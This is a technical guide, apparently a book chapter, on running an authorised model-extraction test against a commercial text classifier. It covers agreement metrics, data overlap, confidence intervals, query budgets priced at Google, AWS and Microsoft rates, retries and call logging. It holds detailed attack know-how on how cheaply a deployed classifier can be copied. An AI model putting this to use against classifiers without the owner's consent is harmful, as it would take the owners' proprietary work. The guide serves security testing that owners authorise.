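In 2019, Krishna and colleagues found a large gap in the opposite direction. They copied a model that answers questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, by sending it real passages with scrambled questions. They compared the copy's answers with the target's using F1, which here measures word overlap. The score was 86.6 on the original development questions but only 59.2 on held-out questions scrambled in the same way as the copy's training queries.

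The copy scored lower on the kind of question it had trained on, but 59.2 was still fairly good, since retrained versions of the target scored only 53.0 against each other on those questions. Anyone who saw only the 86.6 might have assumed the two models behaved alike everywhere. With three classes, two classifiers have fewer ways to differ, so the gap in the invented test would probably be smaller.

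*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's answers, notes that ordinary inputs may never reach some branches of a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A copy can therefore match the target on every ordinary input and still have those branches wrong. The review cites a team that also measured agreement on points drawn evenly from the whole input space. Text drawn this way would be gibberish, so a sample from the query source is a more useful second set for a text classifier.

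### Overlap with the target's own training data

The owner may have trained the target on some of the texts the team has collected, particularly if both used public datasets. In the query set, these texts give the attacker better data than the specification assumed. In the held-out set, they make the target look more accurate on new messages than it is. Their effect on agreement between the copy and the target is less clear. Retrained versions of Krishna and colleagues' target matched more closely on questions from their shared training set (96.9) than on new ones (90.4). But a copy has not trained on the owner's labels, so it may fail to reproduce any odd ones that the target has memorised.

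Oliynyk and colleagues want researchers to check for such overlap with the target's training and test data. An outsider usually can't, but the owner can do it without showing the team any training data. The team sends the owner its normalisation script and a hash of each normalised text. The owner runs the script on its training data, hashes the results and returns the matching hashes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if one character of the text changes, so this method finds only exact duplicates. To find near duplicates, the owner must run the team's similarity search on the texts themselves and report which ones matched.

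The team can then remove the overlapping texts or leave them in and report how many there are. Removing them better fits the invented specification, in which the attacker has no access to the company's data. If the overlap is in the held-out set, the owner should draw replacements at random from the same weeks.

Using recent messages avoids most of the problem. *HateModerate* (2023), a test of hate speech detectors, kept only newly created datasets in its test set because the models might have trained on older ones. The invented company can likewise draw the held-out messages from the weeks after it finished training the current version. If the classifier keeps learning from the messages it receives, the owner also has to exclude the sampled messages from further training.

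### Nested query subsets

The test should measure agreement at several query counts, because a single result at 10,000 queries doesn't show whether an attacker could have reached the same agreement with 2,000. *SoK* recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach a given level of agreement.

To get the texts for each point on the curve, the team shuffles the 10,000 query texts once and takes the first 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so the team sends each text once and reuses the answer. Five separate sets would need 18,500 calls. The specification allows for training at only four sizes, so the team can either use the 500-text subset to check its training script or budget for five more runs and measure all five sizes.

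Because the subsets are nested, having very few complaints in the first 500 texts also affects the results at 1,000 and 2,000. The team can check for this by shuffling the same answers into a different order and training again, which needs more computing time but no more calls. When a selection method such as active learning chooses the texts, the subsets must follow the order in which it chose them, because a random 500 from its final 10,000 would include texts it chose using answers from the other 9,500.

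### How precise the agreement figure is

The 2,000 held-out messages are a sample, and another 2,000 would give a slightly different figure. If the copy agrees with the target on a share *p* of all everyday messages, the share in a random sample of *n* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95 of 100 samples, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which gives the usual interval:

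$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 90 percent agreement on 2,000 texts, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000) = 0.0067, so the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 1.3 percentage points.

| Held-out texts | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | ±1.3 points |
| 500 | 90% | ±2.6 points |
| 200 complaints | 80% | ±5.5 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many texts. A copy that scores 90 percent meets the invented criterion, but its agreement on all everyday traffic could plausibly be between 88.7 and 91.3 percent. To be reasonably sure that the true figure is above 90 percent, the team would need to measure agreement of about 91.3 percent.

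The invented criterion also requires the copy to beat the control model by 5 points. Both models classify the same texts, so the team should count the texts on which only one of them matches the target. Write *b* for those where only the copy does and *c* for those where only the control does. The difference and its interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 180 and *c* is 60, the copy is ahead by 6 points, with an interval of ±1.5. The true lead could be as small as 4.5 points, slightly less than the specification requires.

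These formulas assume that the texts are independent. Hakim and colleagues had groups of related emails in their test sets, so they used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups and records how much the result varies. Their intervals were about twice as wide as intervals that assume independence. If the same were true of the invented held-out set, its 2,000 messages would give the precision of about 500 independent ones. Drawing at most one message per customer reduces the problem but underrepresents customers who write often. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

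### Oversampling a rare class

Complaints make up 10 percent of the invented traffic, so a random held-out set contains only about 200. At 80 percent agreement, the interval for complaints is ±5.5 points, which may be too wide for an owner who mainly worries about them. The owner can draw more complaints by using the class that the target recorded when each message arrived. The held-out set might then have 800 messages labelled "other", 600 questions and 600 complaints, which would narrow the interval for complaints to ±3.2 points at the same agreement.

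The overall figure now needs reweighting, because complaints make up 30 percent of the sample but 10 percent of the traffic. Write *w* for a class's share of the traffic and *A* for the agreement within that class:

$$A_{\text{overall}}=\sum_c w_c A_c$$

Suppose agreement is 94 percent for "other", 86 percent for questions and 80 percent for complaints. The weighted agreement is 0.6 × 94 + 0.3 × 86 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.2 percent. A plain count of matches over the 2,000 texts would give 87.4 percent, and the copy would appear to miss the threshold.

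The interval for the weighted figure is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{w_c^2\,A_c(1-A_c)}{n_c}}$$

where *n* is the number of held-out texts in the class. This comes to ±1.3 points, the same as for a random sample after rounding, so the extra precision on complaints costs almost nothing here. The accuracy figures need the same weights.

The weights must match how the owner sampled the messages. If the owner has updated the target since a message arrived, the new version may label a recorded complaint as a question, but the message keeps the weight assigned to complaints. Without recorded classes, the team would have to find complaints by sending random messages to the target, which would take about ten calls per complaint.

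### Common errors

Tuning on the held-out set is the easiest mistake to make, because each look at the scores seems harmless. Say a team trains 20 copies with different settings, each of which would agree with the target on 90 percent of everyday traffic, and reports the one with the best held-out score. If the copies' chance errors were independent, that score would average about 91.3 percent. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because the copies are tested on the same texts. Retraining after a poor held-out result and measuring again also inflates the score. Dai and colleagues used a validation set to choose among the saved versions of each copy, which is the right use for one. It also helps if a colleague who trains no models keeps the held-out answers until the settings are final. A team that has already tuned on the held-out set can ask the owner for a fresh sample.

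The held-out texts can also influence which queries the team sends. A team might search the public pool for texts that resemble the held-out ones, or give a language model a few held-out texts to imitate. The leakage rate stays at zero because the sets share no duplicates, but the attacker in the specification could not have done this without seeing the held-out texts. Whoever chooses the queries should work from the public documentation and the public pool.

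Splitting after augmentation brings back the problem with families of emails. Augmentation means making extra training texts from existing ones, such as by rewording them or repeating examples of a rare class. If each message has three reworded versions and a random 70 percent of all texts go into the query set, the chance that a held-out text has no relative there is 0.3³, or less than 3 percent. Arango and colleagues found that one leading hate speech detector had repeated examples of the rare classes before the split, so identical tweets could end up on both sides. Another had learned its numerical representation of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Both had F1 scores above 90 percent, which fell below 80 percent once the researchers corrected the errors. A team that wants extra training texts should make them after the split, using only texts in the query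 set.

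## What the queries cost, and who would pay it

The owner can use the attack cost to see how much an attacker would have to spend to copy the classifier. The test cost is higher because the team also has to measure the copy and check that the target behaves consistently. A report that gives the team's whole bill as the price of the attack makes the classifier look harder to copy than it is.

### Which calls an attacker would need

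The attack cost covers the query set and the 1,000 validation texts, because an attacker would also have to buy the target's answers to the validation texts to tune the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore say that validation texts labelled by the target should "ideally" count towards the query budget. An attacker could avoid the validation cost by fixing every setting in advance, but the team may leave that cost out only if it trains its own copy the same way.

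Collecting the 2,000 held-out answers adds to the cost of the test but not to the cost of an attack, because those answers don't improve the copy. An attacker who wants to know the agreement rate can get a rough estimate from the validation set. Only the team pays for repeat queries, which check whether the same text gets the same answer, and for drift checks, which show whether the owner has changed the model during the run.

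Validation weighs most heavily when the query set is small. The team trains copies on nested subsets of the same answers, so each point on its curve has its own attack cost. At the invented price, with an average of 1.4 billing units per text, the costs are:

| Query texts | Attack cost with 1,000 validation texts | Query texts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2.10 | $0.70 |
| 1,000 | $2.80 | $1.40 |
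| 2,000 | $4.20 | $2.80 |
| 5,000 | $8.40 | $7.00 |
| 10,000 | $15.40 | $14.00 |

A sensible attacker with 1,500 calls would not use two thirds of them on validation, so the cost in the first row is too high. The team can correct this by using only 125 of the validation texts to choose the settings for its smallest copy. The attack would then take 625 calls and cost 88 cents, with 20 percent of the calls used for validation, the same share that Pal and colleagues set aside.

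If the copy first passes the 90 percent threshold with 5,000 query texts, the price to quote is $8.40, because the attacker didn't need the other 5,000 texts in the budget.

### The full count

The provider's charge is the sum, over every attempt it bills, of the billing units times the unit price:

$$\text{Charge}=\sum_j u_j\,p$$

Here *u* is the number of billing units in attempt *j*, and *p* is the price per unit, $0.001 in the invented test.

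If 70 percent of the messages fit into one unit, 20 percent need two and 10 percent need three, the average message uses 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4 units. The team has to round each message up to whole units before averaging. Two messages of 200 and 1,200 characters average 700 characters, which would suggest one unit each, but together they use three.

| Purpose | Calls | Charge | Part of the attack cost |
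|---|---|---|---|
| Query set | 10,000 | $14.00 | Yes |
| Validation set | 1,000 | $1.40 | Yes |
| Held-out set | 2,000 | $2.80 | No |
| Pilot | 200 | $0.28 | No |
| Repeats | 400 | $0.56 | No |
| Drift checks | 1,000 | $1.40 | No |
| All planned calls | 14,600 | $20.44 | |

If 3 percent of the calls fail and the script retries each one once, the 438 retries add $0.61, provided that the company bills both attempts. The total is then 15,038 attempts and $21.05. The cap in the authorisation has to cover this total and leave some room for more failures than expected, and 16,000 attempts would be enough.

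An attacker would also have failed calls and would probably make some trial calls. If calls failed as often as the team's did, retries would add 46 cents to the $15.40, and a pilot like the team's would add 28 cents. Including these amounts hardly changes the total, but the report should state whether the team did so.

Testing a second way of selecting texts can cost more than all the team's checks together. Suppose random sampling and the K-center rule each select 10,000 texts from the pool of 50,000. If the two selections are unrelated, they will share about 2,000 texts, so the second adds about 8,000 calls, or about $11.20. Sending the whole pool once, so that the team can replay any method offline, costs $70. These extra calls don't raise the attack cost, since an attacker would pick one method. The methods can still differ in price, because a rule that selects more long messages costs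 more for the same number of calls.

### What providers charge

The invented price resembles real ones. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business) gave these terms in August 2026:

| Service | Billing unit | Free each month | First paid price per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google sentiment analysis | 1,000 characters | 5,000 units | $1.00 |
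| Google content classification | 1,000 characters | 30,000 units | $2.00 |
| Amazon sentiment analysis | 100 characters, with a minimum of three units | 50,000 units for the first 12 months | $0.10 |
| Amazon custom classification, as a batch job | 100 characters, with a minimum of three units | None | $0.50 |

The size of the billing unit affects short texts most. Before free allowances, a thousand messages of 80 characters cost 30 cents on Amazon's sentiment service and $1 on Google's. Messages of 1,000 characters cost the same on both. At 1,001 characters, Amazon's charge rises by a tenth, and Google's doubles if Google rounds up.

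Free allowances can cover the whole cost. The whole hypothetical test uses about 21,000 units including retries, less than Google's free monthly allowance for content classification. On Google's sentiment service, the attack's 15,400 units would cost $10.40.

Microsoft also bills by units of 1,000 characters, which it calls text records. In Microsoft's *Add natural language capabilities with a single API call*, a document of 7,500 characters counts as eight records, and several language features share 5,000 free records a month. The price depends on the customer's agreement, the date of purchase and the exchange rate, so the team should look it up in the account it will use. Microsoft counts each character a reader sees as one, while Google counts Unicode characters, several of which can make up a single emoji.

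Google Cloud lists "$1.00" under the heading "Price per 1,000-character unit". Taken literally, that would make the invented attack cost $10,400. An older guide from O'Reilly gives the same price per 1,000 units, and published estimates of attack costs fit that reading. Google also says it rounds most requests "to the nearest 1,000" characters. Its example, with texts of 800, 1,500 and 600 characters, comes to four units whether one rounds to the nearest thousand or always up, so it doesn't show whether a text of 1,200 characters is charged as one unit or two.

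Similarly, one of AWS's worked examples bills comments of 100 characters at one unit each, although the same price list sets a minimum of three units. If the minimum applies, the example's total of $4,250 for 100 million comments is too low. The pilot can resolve such questions if it includes a few messages on either side of each billing boundary.

None of the three price lists states whether failed calls cost anything. Microsoft bills for text records "submitted to the service", which might include texts it failed to classify. Until the pilot shows otherwise, the team should assume it pays for every attempt.

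Google lets a customer request several kinds of analysis in one call but charges for each as a separate request, so one setting in the script can double the bill. A team that wants only a class can avoid the extra charge by requesting nothing else.

#### Whose account pays

Large customers pay less per unit. Google's price for sentiment analysis falls to 50 cents per 1,000 units after the first million in a month and to 25 cents after five million. If the team makes its calls from the client's busy account, the 20,440 planned units might cost $10.22 or $5.11, and a client with a prepaid monthly volume might see no extra charge. A company testing its own service will usually waive the fee. The report should still state what the attack would cost a new outside customer, after that customer's free allowance.

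The owner can face costs that no attacker would see. A company that runs a custom classifier on AWS for immediate answers pays $0.0005 a second for each unit of capacity, which handles 100 characters a second. Suppose the invented company put a staging copy on this service and the messages averaged 900 characters. Ten messages a second would need 90 units for 25 minutes and cost about $68. Sending one message a second would need only nine units, but for ten times as long, so the cost would be the same.

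That is already three times the charge for the queries, and forgetting to switch the service off would cost even more. AWS advises customers to delete the endpoint when they finish because the charge continues while it is active. Nine units left running over a 60-hour weekend would cost $972. An attacker who queries the production service pays only what the company charges its customers.

#### Classifiers built on language models

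Some classifiers are a large language model with an instruction such as "Label this message as a complaint, a question or other". Providers of such models usually bill by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and charge more for tokens that the model writes than for tokens that it reads. The charge for one call is

$$(t_{\text{instruction}}+t_{\text{text}})\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{answer}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

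where each *t* is a number of tokens and each *p* is the price of one token.

The attack's 11,000 calls would cost $5.78 if each had a 300-token instruction, a 200-token message and a 5-token answer, at invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. More than half of that would pay for reading the same instruction 11,000 times. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the provider billed for them, the cost would rise by $27.50.

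Who pays depends on how the company sells its API. If it passes on token charges, the attacker pays about $33. If it charges the invented price per message, the attacker pays $15.40 and the company pays the $33, so it loses money on every batch the attacker sends.

### Time, labels and computing

Rate limits make the test slower but not more expensive. All 15,038 attempts take 25 minutes at the invented limit of 10 calls a second, and 4.2 hours if the script makes one call a second.

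Microsoft's *data limits* allow similar speeds. The standard tier accepts 1,000 requests a minute, and each sentiment analysis request may hold up to ten texts. With one text per request, the invented test would take about 15 minutes. With ten, it would need 1,504 requests and could finish in about two minutes. Grouping texts saves time but not money, because Microsoft charges for each text. A text longer than 5,120 characters returns an error unless the customer uses the slower batch mode. Splitting it would produce several answers instead of one, so very long messages are a poor choice for the query set.

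Monthly limits are a bigger obstacle. Custom text classifiers have the same limit of 1,000 requests a minute, according to Microsoft's *service limits*, but the free tier allows only 5,000 text records a month, a third of what the invented attack needs.

Human labels probably cost more than everything the team buys from the provider. To report accuracy, the team needs two annotators to read the 2,000 held-out messages. At 20 seconds a message, they need 22 hours in total. At an invented wage of $25 an hour, the labels cost $556, about 27 times the charge for the planned calls. If the annotators disagree on a tenth of the messages, a third person needs about another hour to decide. The control model may also need labelled texts, and one annotator takes five and a half hours to label 1,000 of them. A team that reports only how often the copy agrees with the deployed classifier can skip the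 held-out labels.

The invented test also includes 25 training runs. If a run takes 20 minutes on average on a rented processor at $2 an hour, the computing costs $17. An attacker needs fewer runs because he doesn't have to repeat each one five times to measure how much the results vary, but he does have to try different settings. Ten runs would cost him $6.70 at the same rate, bringing the total cost of his attack to about $22.

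Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the prices reported for attacks on public APIs cover only the queries, not the training or the search for an architecture and settings. It is best to report computing time in hours as well as its cost in dollars, because a reader may own the hardware or pay a different rate.

### Published estimates

The best-known price for copying a text classifier is $62.35, a 2019 estimate by Krishna and colleagues. They queried their own sentiment classifier 67,349 times and used Google's price calculator to estimate what Google would have charged. The figure matches a rate of $1 per 1,000 units after the first 5,000, which are free. Google's list price for that many units is the same today.

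Their other estimates show how longer texts affect the bill. Google didn't sell a service for answering questions about a passage, so the team used the prices of its other language services and the lengths of the texts in the original datasets. They estimated that 87,599 questions with their passages would cost $115.01. If the free units were deducted here too, the queries averaged about 1.37 units each, close to the invented average of 1.4.

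He et al. (2021) estimated that copying their four classifiers would cost between $7.10 and $520 at Google's prices. The cheapest copy needed 7,098 queries and the most expensive needed 520,000. IBM's prices were three times as high, so the same queries would cost between $21.30 and $1,560.

The two papers calculated costs differently. He et al. didn't subtract the free units, and their totals are consistent with a charge of one unit per text. Subtracting the free units would have reduced the cost of their cheapest attack to about $2.10. But Yelp reviews can exceed 1,000 characters, so $520 is probably too low. Both papers also based their costs on sending as many queries as there were texts in the target's training set, a number an attacker wouldn't know and might not need to reach.

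### What more queries buy

The first few thousand answers do most of the work on an easy task. Krishna and colleagues trained copies of their sentiment classifier with different numbers of queries. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent, next to the query charge at Google's current price, assuming one unit per text and a single month:

| Queries | Charge | Copy from Wikipedia text | Copy from random words |
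|---|---|---|---|
| 6,735 | $2 | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| 13,470 | $8 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 33,675 | $29 | 91.7 | 89.0 |
| 67,349 | $62 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| 134,698 | $130 | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| 336,745 | $332 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 673,490 | $668 | 91.4 | 90.1 |

The target classified 93.1 percent of the sentences correctly. With Wikipedia text, a copy trained on a tenth of the 67,349 queries came within two points of the copy trained on all of them. After 33,675 queries, accuracy only fluctuated by a few tenths of a point, so an attacker who paid $668 instead of $29 would have gained nothing the experiment could detect.

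On harder tasks, the copy's accuracy levels off only after more queries. On MNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences relate, accuracy rose from 68.0 percent with 39,270 queries to 77.8 percent with 392,702, and a further tenfold increase raised it only to 79.3 percent. With 943 queries to the classifier that answers yes-or-no questions, the copy was right 62.1 percent of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored the same, so the copy probably learned nothing useful from those queries.

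These curves show accuracy, but agreement with the target may keep rising after accuracy levels off. Using fifty times as many yes-or-no questions raised that copy's agreement by 12 points but its accuracy by only 6. A team that stops buying answers when accuracy levels off could therefore underestimate how closely an attacker could imitate the target.

The value of extra queries also depends on how much the copy can still improve. He and colleagues queried two of their targets with Amazon reviews and then used five times as many. The extra queries for the Trustpilot classifier, which would have cost about $89, raised the copy's accuracy by half a point because the copy already nearly matched the target. Those for the blog classifier, which would have cost $28, raised the copy's accuracy by 4.6 points.

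#### What raises the number needed

Querying with unsuitable texts is the most obvious reason for a large bill. In the table above, 33,675 random strings produced a slightly worse copy than 6,735 Wikipedia sentences. The extreme case is image classifiers, where Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks using only artificial images typically needed at least 100 queries for every example in the target's training set, and often millions in all. They doubt that such attacks are a practical threat to complex tasks.

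Rare classes also increase the number of queries needed. Complaints make up a tenth of the invented target's answers, so if the public pool has the same mix, 10,000 random queries yield about 1,000 complaints. If complaints made up 1 percent, collecting 1,000 would take about 100,000 queries and cost $140. With 50 equally common classes, 10,000 queries give only about 200 examples of each. The number can also rise if the answers don't include probabilities, the substitute isn't pretrained or the threshold is stricter.

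Because targets differ so much, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest judging the number of queries relative to the difficulty of the task. One way is to divide it by the number of texts the owner used to train the target. If the invented company used 50,000 labelled messages, the attack takes 11,000 / 50,000 = 0.22 queries per training text. Most of the attacks with real images had ratios between 0.01 and 1. Oliynyk and colleagues also mention dividing by the number of weights in the target, but this works badly for a classifier built on BERT, since an attacker can start from the same public model.

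### Why a low price does not prove a high risk

The $15.40 is the price of 11,000 answers, whether or not the copy trained on them is useful, so it would be a misleading headline figure for the report.

The attacker may also have been able to train a similar classifier on human labels. When Krishna and colleagues trained their own sentiment classifier on a tenth of the human-labelled sentences, it was right 90.4 percent of the time. The copy trained on the same number of the target's answers was right 89.6 percent of the time. The target's answers were no better than human labels, but they were much cheaper. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 37 hours to label 6,735 sentences, while labelling them through the target would cost $2.

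Extraction mostly saves labelling work, at least on this task. For the invented test, one person would need 61 hours to label the 11,000 texts, which costs about $1,500 at $25 an hour. An owner whose classes are specific to the business should worry about that saving, because nobody else has the labels. If a good public dataset with the same classes exists, an attacker saves very little.

A low price also doesn't guarantee access. According to a survey of practitioners cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, outsiders can't query most deployed models at all, and some models allow fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. The second most common answer was an unlimited number, though, so a cheap attack is still easy against many classifiers.

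A high price is not a good defence against copying. Classifying five million short texts would cost about $3,000 at Google's current rates, which a rival company could easily afford, and would take six days at 10 calls a second. To make the hypothetical attack cost $10,000, the provider would have to charge 65 cents per billing unit, 650 times its present price. That would drive away honest customers long before it deterred the attacker.

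## Making the calls: failures, retries and a target that changes

The hypothetical budget assumes that only 3 percent of calls fail, but a carelessly written script can fill those gaps with classes the target never returned, and the texts that fail are often the most difficult ones. The target can also change while the script is running, in which case the team trains the copy on one model's answers and tests it against a different model.

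### Types of failure

Every reply from a web API includes a status code, a three-digit number that shows the outcome of the request. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server failed.

| Failure | Usual sign | Retry? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Status 429 or a "throttling" error | Yes, after a longer wait | Send more slowly |
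| Server error | Status 500, 502, 503 or 504 | Yes | Pause the run if errors continue |
| Timeout | No reply within the time limit | Yes | Assume the first attempt may appear on the bill |
| Text too long | Status 400 with a size error | No | Record the failure and leave the text as it is |
| Unsupported language | Status 400 with a language error | No | Record the failure |
| Policy block | A refusal or a content filter message | No | Record the failure and leave the text as it is |
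| Partly failed batch | Status 200 with a list of errors | Only texts with a temporary error | Match answers to texts by index |
| Empty or malformed answer | Status 200 without a valid class | Once | Save the raw reply and record the failure |

The script should read the provider's error code as well as the HTTP status. For example, according to the AWS guide *Retry behavior*, AWS's client software retries a status 400 with the code "RequestTimeout" but not one with "ValidationException", because an invalid request would fail again.

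The team shouldn't shorten a text that is too long or reword one that a filter has blocked, because the edited text may belong to a different class. Rewording texts until they get past a filter would also rightly alarm the owner.

If the service stops accepting the team's key, the owner may have withdrawn access on purpose. The team should pause the run and call the agreed contact, and it must not continue from another account.

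#### Batches that partly fail

Some services accept several texts in one request. Amazon's sentiment service takes up to 25, according to AWS's *BatchDetectSentiment*, and a successful request returns status 200 with a list of results and a list of errors. The status can be 200 even if all 25 texts fail, in which case the list of results is empty.

A script that pairs texts with results by their position in the list will mismatch them without warning when a call fails and returns no result. If the call for the third of 25 messages fails, the list has 24 results, and the third result belongs to the fourth message. The script would then give each of the 22 messages from 3 to 24 the class of the message after it, and message 25 would get no class.

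The script should use the index in each result to match it to its text. Each error can also include an index, a code and a description, but all three fields are optional in AWS's *BatchItemError*. The safest way to find the failed texts is therefore to look for those whose index is missing from the results.

#### Successful replies without a usable answer

A reply with status 200 may contain an empty string, a login page, or a class that isn't on the list. A classifier built on a language model may return "This seems to be a complaint about delivery" instead of a single word. For the invented target, the script should check that the class is one of the three and that all three probabilities are present and add up to 1, allowing for rounding. The team should also decide before the run whether a sentence containing "complaint" counts as an answer.

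### Retrying without making things worse

A second attempt often succeeds when the fault is temporary. It also takes up more of the server's time, and if the server is already overloaded, many retries can prolong the problem. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" for this reason.

The usual solution is to wait longer after each failure and to choose the exact wait at random. AWS uses this formula:

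$$\text{delay}=r\times\min(20\text{ s},\; b\times 2^{k})$$

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *k* is 0 before the first retry, 1 before the second, and so on. The base *b* is 1 second for rate limits and 0.05 seconds for other temporary errors. After a rate limit error, the first retry comes within 1 second, the second within 2 and the third within 4, and no wait exceeds 20 seconds. When a script sends several calls in parallel, the random factor spreads out the retries of calls that fail together.

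This version of AWS's behaviour is optional until it becomes the default, and the older version uses different delays, so the team should record the version and settings of its client software.

#### When the provider names the wait

A reply with status 429 or 503 may include a Retry-After header. According to the reference site http.dev, the header gives either a number of seconds or a date and time. The script should wait at least that long, even if its own formula gives a shorter delay.

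Some AWS services use a similar header, x-amz-retry-after, which gives the wait in milliseconds. A script that reads 2,000 milliseconds as 2,000 seconds will wait about 33 minutes instead of two seconds. The opposite mistake is worse, because a script that reads 60 seconds as 60 milliseconds will retry almost immediately, when the server specified a one-minute wait.

#### How many attempts

AWS's client makes three attempts by default, including the first. Three attempts per text is a reasonable cap for the invented test too, but if every call failed, the 14,600 planned calls would become 43,800, far more than the 16,000 the owner approved. The script therefore also needs to count calls across the whole run and stop at the agreed limit.

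Retries can multiply when two pieces of software both retry failed calls. If the client tries three times and the team's script calls the client three times, one text can cause nine calls. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a chain of five services that each try three times, which increases the load on the last one by a factor of 243. It recommends retrying in only one place. For an extraction test, that place should be the team's script, because a client that retries automatically returns only the final result, so the failed attempts are missing from the log. Setting the maximum number of attempts to 1 turns off retries in AWS's client.

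The script should also pause the whole run when several calls fail in a row. If 3 percent of calls failed independently, five consecutive failures would occur in about one run in 3,000, so they almost certainly mean an outage or a fault in the script. Without a pause, the script can use up all three attempts on each of hundreds of messages in a few minutes and record them all as failures.

#### Timeouts and double billing

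A timeout means only that no reply came in time. The server may never have received the text, or it may have classified it too late. In the second case, the provider may bill for both the original call and the retry. The team can check for double billing by comparing the log with the provider's usage record at the end of each day.

Classifying a message twice is usually harmless, but the team should ask what else the service does with each message. If the invented company's system opened a support ticket for every complaint, a retry could open a second ticket, and an employee might answer both.

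Amazon's engineers often set a time limit that only about 1 call in 1,000 would exceed in normal operation. A pilot of 200 calls is too small to estimate that limit, so the team should set a generous one, because a limit that is too short causes retries of calls that would have succeeded. If the slowest pilot reply took 2 seconds, a limit of 10 seconds is sensible.

### The call log

The log needs one row for every attempt, including the failures. Three rows from the invented test might look like this:

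| Text | Attempt | Sent | Status | Error | Version | Units | Raw answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-00417 | 1 | 10:02:11 | None | Timeout after 10 s | Unknown | 2 | None |
| Q-00417 | 2 | 10:02:22 | 200 | None | 3.2 | 2 | other 0.08, question 0.11, complaint 0.81 |
| H-01203 | 1 | 10:02:23 | 400 | Text too long | Unknown | 6 | The full error message |

The units are the team's own estimate. The time should include the date and time zone. It's best to write each row before sending the call and complete it when the reply arrives. If the script crashes, the unfinished rows show which texts the provider may already have processed.

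Each text needs a unique identifier so that predictions can be matched to it. In one speech dataset from HAPI (described below), the most widely used record of commercial classifiers' answers, several examples shared an identifier but had different predictions from the same provider in the same period. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) had to exclude that dataset because there was no way to tell which prediction belonged to which example.

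HAPI also shows why the log should keep the service's full answer. HAPI kept only the winning class's score, so when Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) used its records to train copies in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, they had to fill in the other scores by dividing the remaining probability equally. With three classes and a top score of 0.70, the other two each get 0.15, whatever scores the service returned for them.

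If a call's reply arrives late and its retry also returns an answer, the team should keep the first usable answer for training. The second can help check, without another query, whether the target gives the same answer to the same input.

### Missing answers

#### Why failures are rarely random

A server error can occur with any message, but most other failures depend on the text. Long messages exceed size limits, and in customer service the long ones are often complaints. Abusive messages trigger content filters. A message in Polish may fail because the service doesn't support Polish.

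Language also affects how much text fits within the size limit. AWS allows 5 KB of UTF-8 text per document, and in UTF-8 a plain English letter takes one byte while most Japanese characters take three. An English review can therefore have about 5,000 characters, but a Japanese one only about 1,700.

A service can reject a whole type of query. Liang and colleagues note that commercial image services reject pictures of random noise, which defeats attacks that rely on them. A text service that rejected gibberish would likewise defeat attacks that rely on random-word queries.

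Even server errors can affect mostly one kind of text if the script sends similar texts together. For example, if all the complaints are at the end of the file, an outage in the last few minutes of the run removes mostly complaints. Shuffling the texts first avoids this.

#### Never fill in a default class

A failed call must be recorded as a failure in the data. Many programs choose the class with the highest score, so if a failed call is stored as a row of zeros, they return the first class on the list, which is "other" for the invented target.

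Suppose 300 of the 10,000 query texts fail, 200 of them long complaints, and the script records them all as "other". The query set has about 1,000 complaints, so the copy would learn the wrong class for a fifth of them. In the held-out set, the same error would count as agreement whenever the copy also predicted "other", even though the target had returned no label.

#### Replacing query texts

The team may replace query and validation texts that fail permanently, since an attacker would do the same. Before the run, it should draw a reserve list of perhaps 500 public messages, remove duplicates in the usual way and fix their order. The next message on the list replaces each failed text, so the subset of 1,000 texts stays the same size. Fixing the list in advance prevents anyone from picking convenient replacements. The failed attempts still count towards the cost of the attack.

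The replacements will mostly be ordinary messages, so the final query set will have fewer long complaints than the public pool. This is realistic, because an attacker couldn't get the target's answers to the long ones either.

#### Reporting held-out failures

Replacing held-out texts whose calls fail would skew the sample of the company's traffic toward easier texts. The team should instead retry them later in the run, while the target is still the same version, and then report how many remain unanswered.

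Suppose 60 of the 2,000 held-out messages get no answer, and the copy agrees with the target on 1,746 of the other 1,940. Agreement on the answered texts is 1,746 / 1,940 = 90.0 percent, which just meets the threshold. For all 2,000 texts, the team can give only a range. Write *m* for the matches, *a* for the answered texts and *n* for all the texts. Then

$$\frac{m}{n}\;\le\;\text{agreement on all texts}\;\le\;\frac{m+(n-a)}{n}$$

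The lower limit assumes the copy would have disagreed with the target on every missing text, and the upper limit assumes it would have agreed on all of them. In the example, the limits are 1,746 / 2,000 = 87.3 percent and 1,806 / 2,000 = 90.3 percent.

To match on 90 percent of all the texts, or 1,800, the copy would have to match on 54 of the 60 missing messages. That is the same rate as on the rest, which is probably too optimistic if the missing messages are unusually long or abusive. The range also leaves out sampling error, which adds about 1.3 points on either side.

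The range means something slightly different depending on why a call failed. The target would normally return a class for a text that failed because of an outage, but it never returns one for a text that the service always rejects, so a copy that labels a rejected text does something the target can't. The team can reasonably leave those texts out and report agreement on "messages that the service accepts", provided that it also reports how many were rejected.

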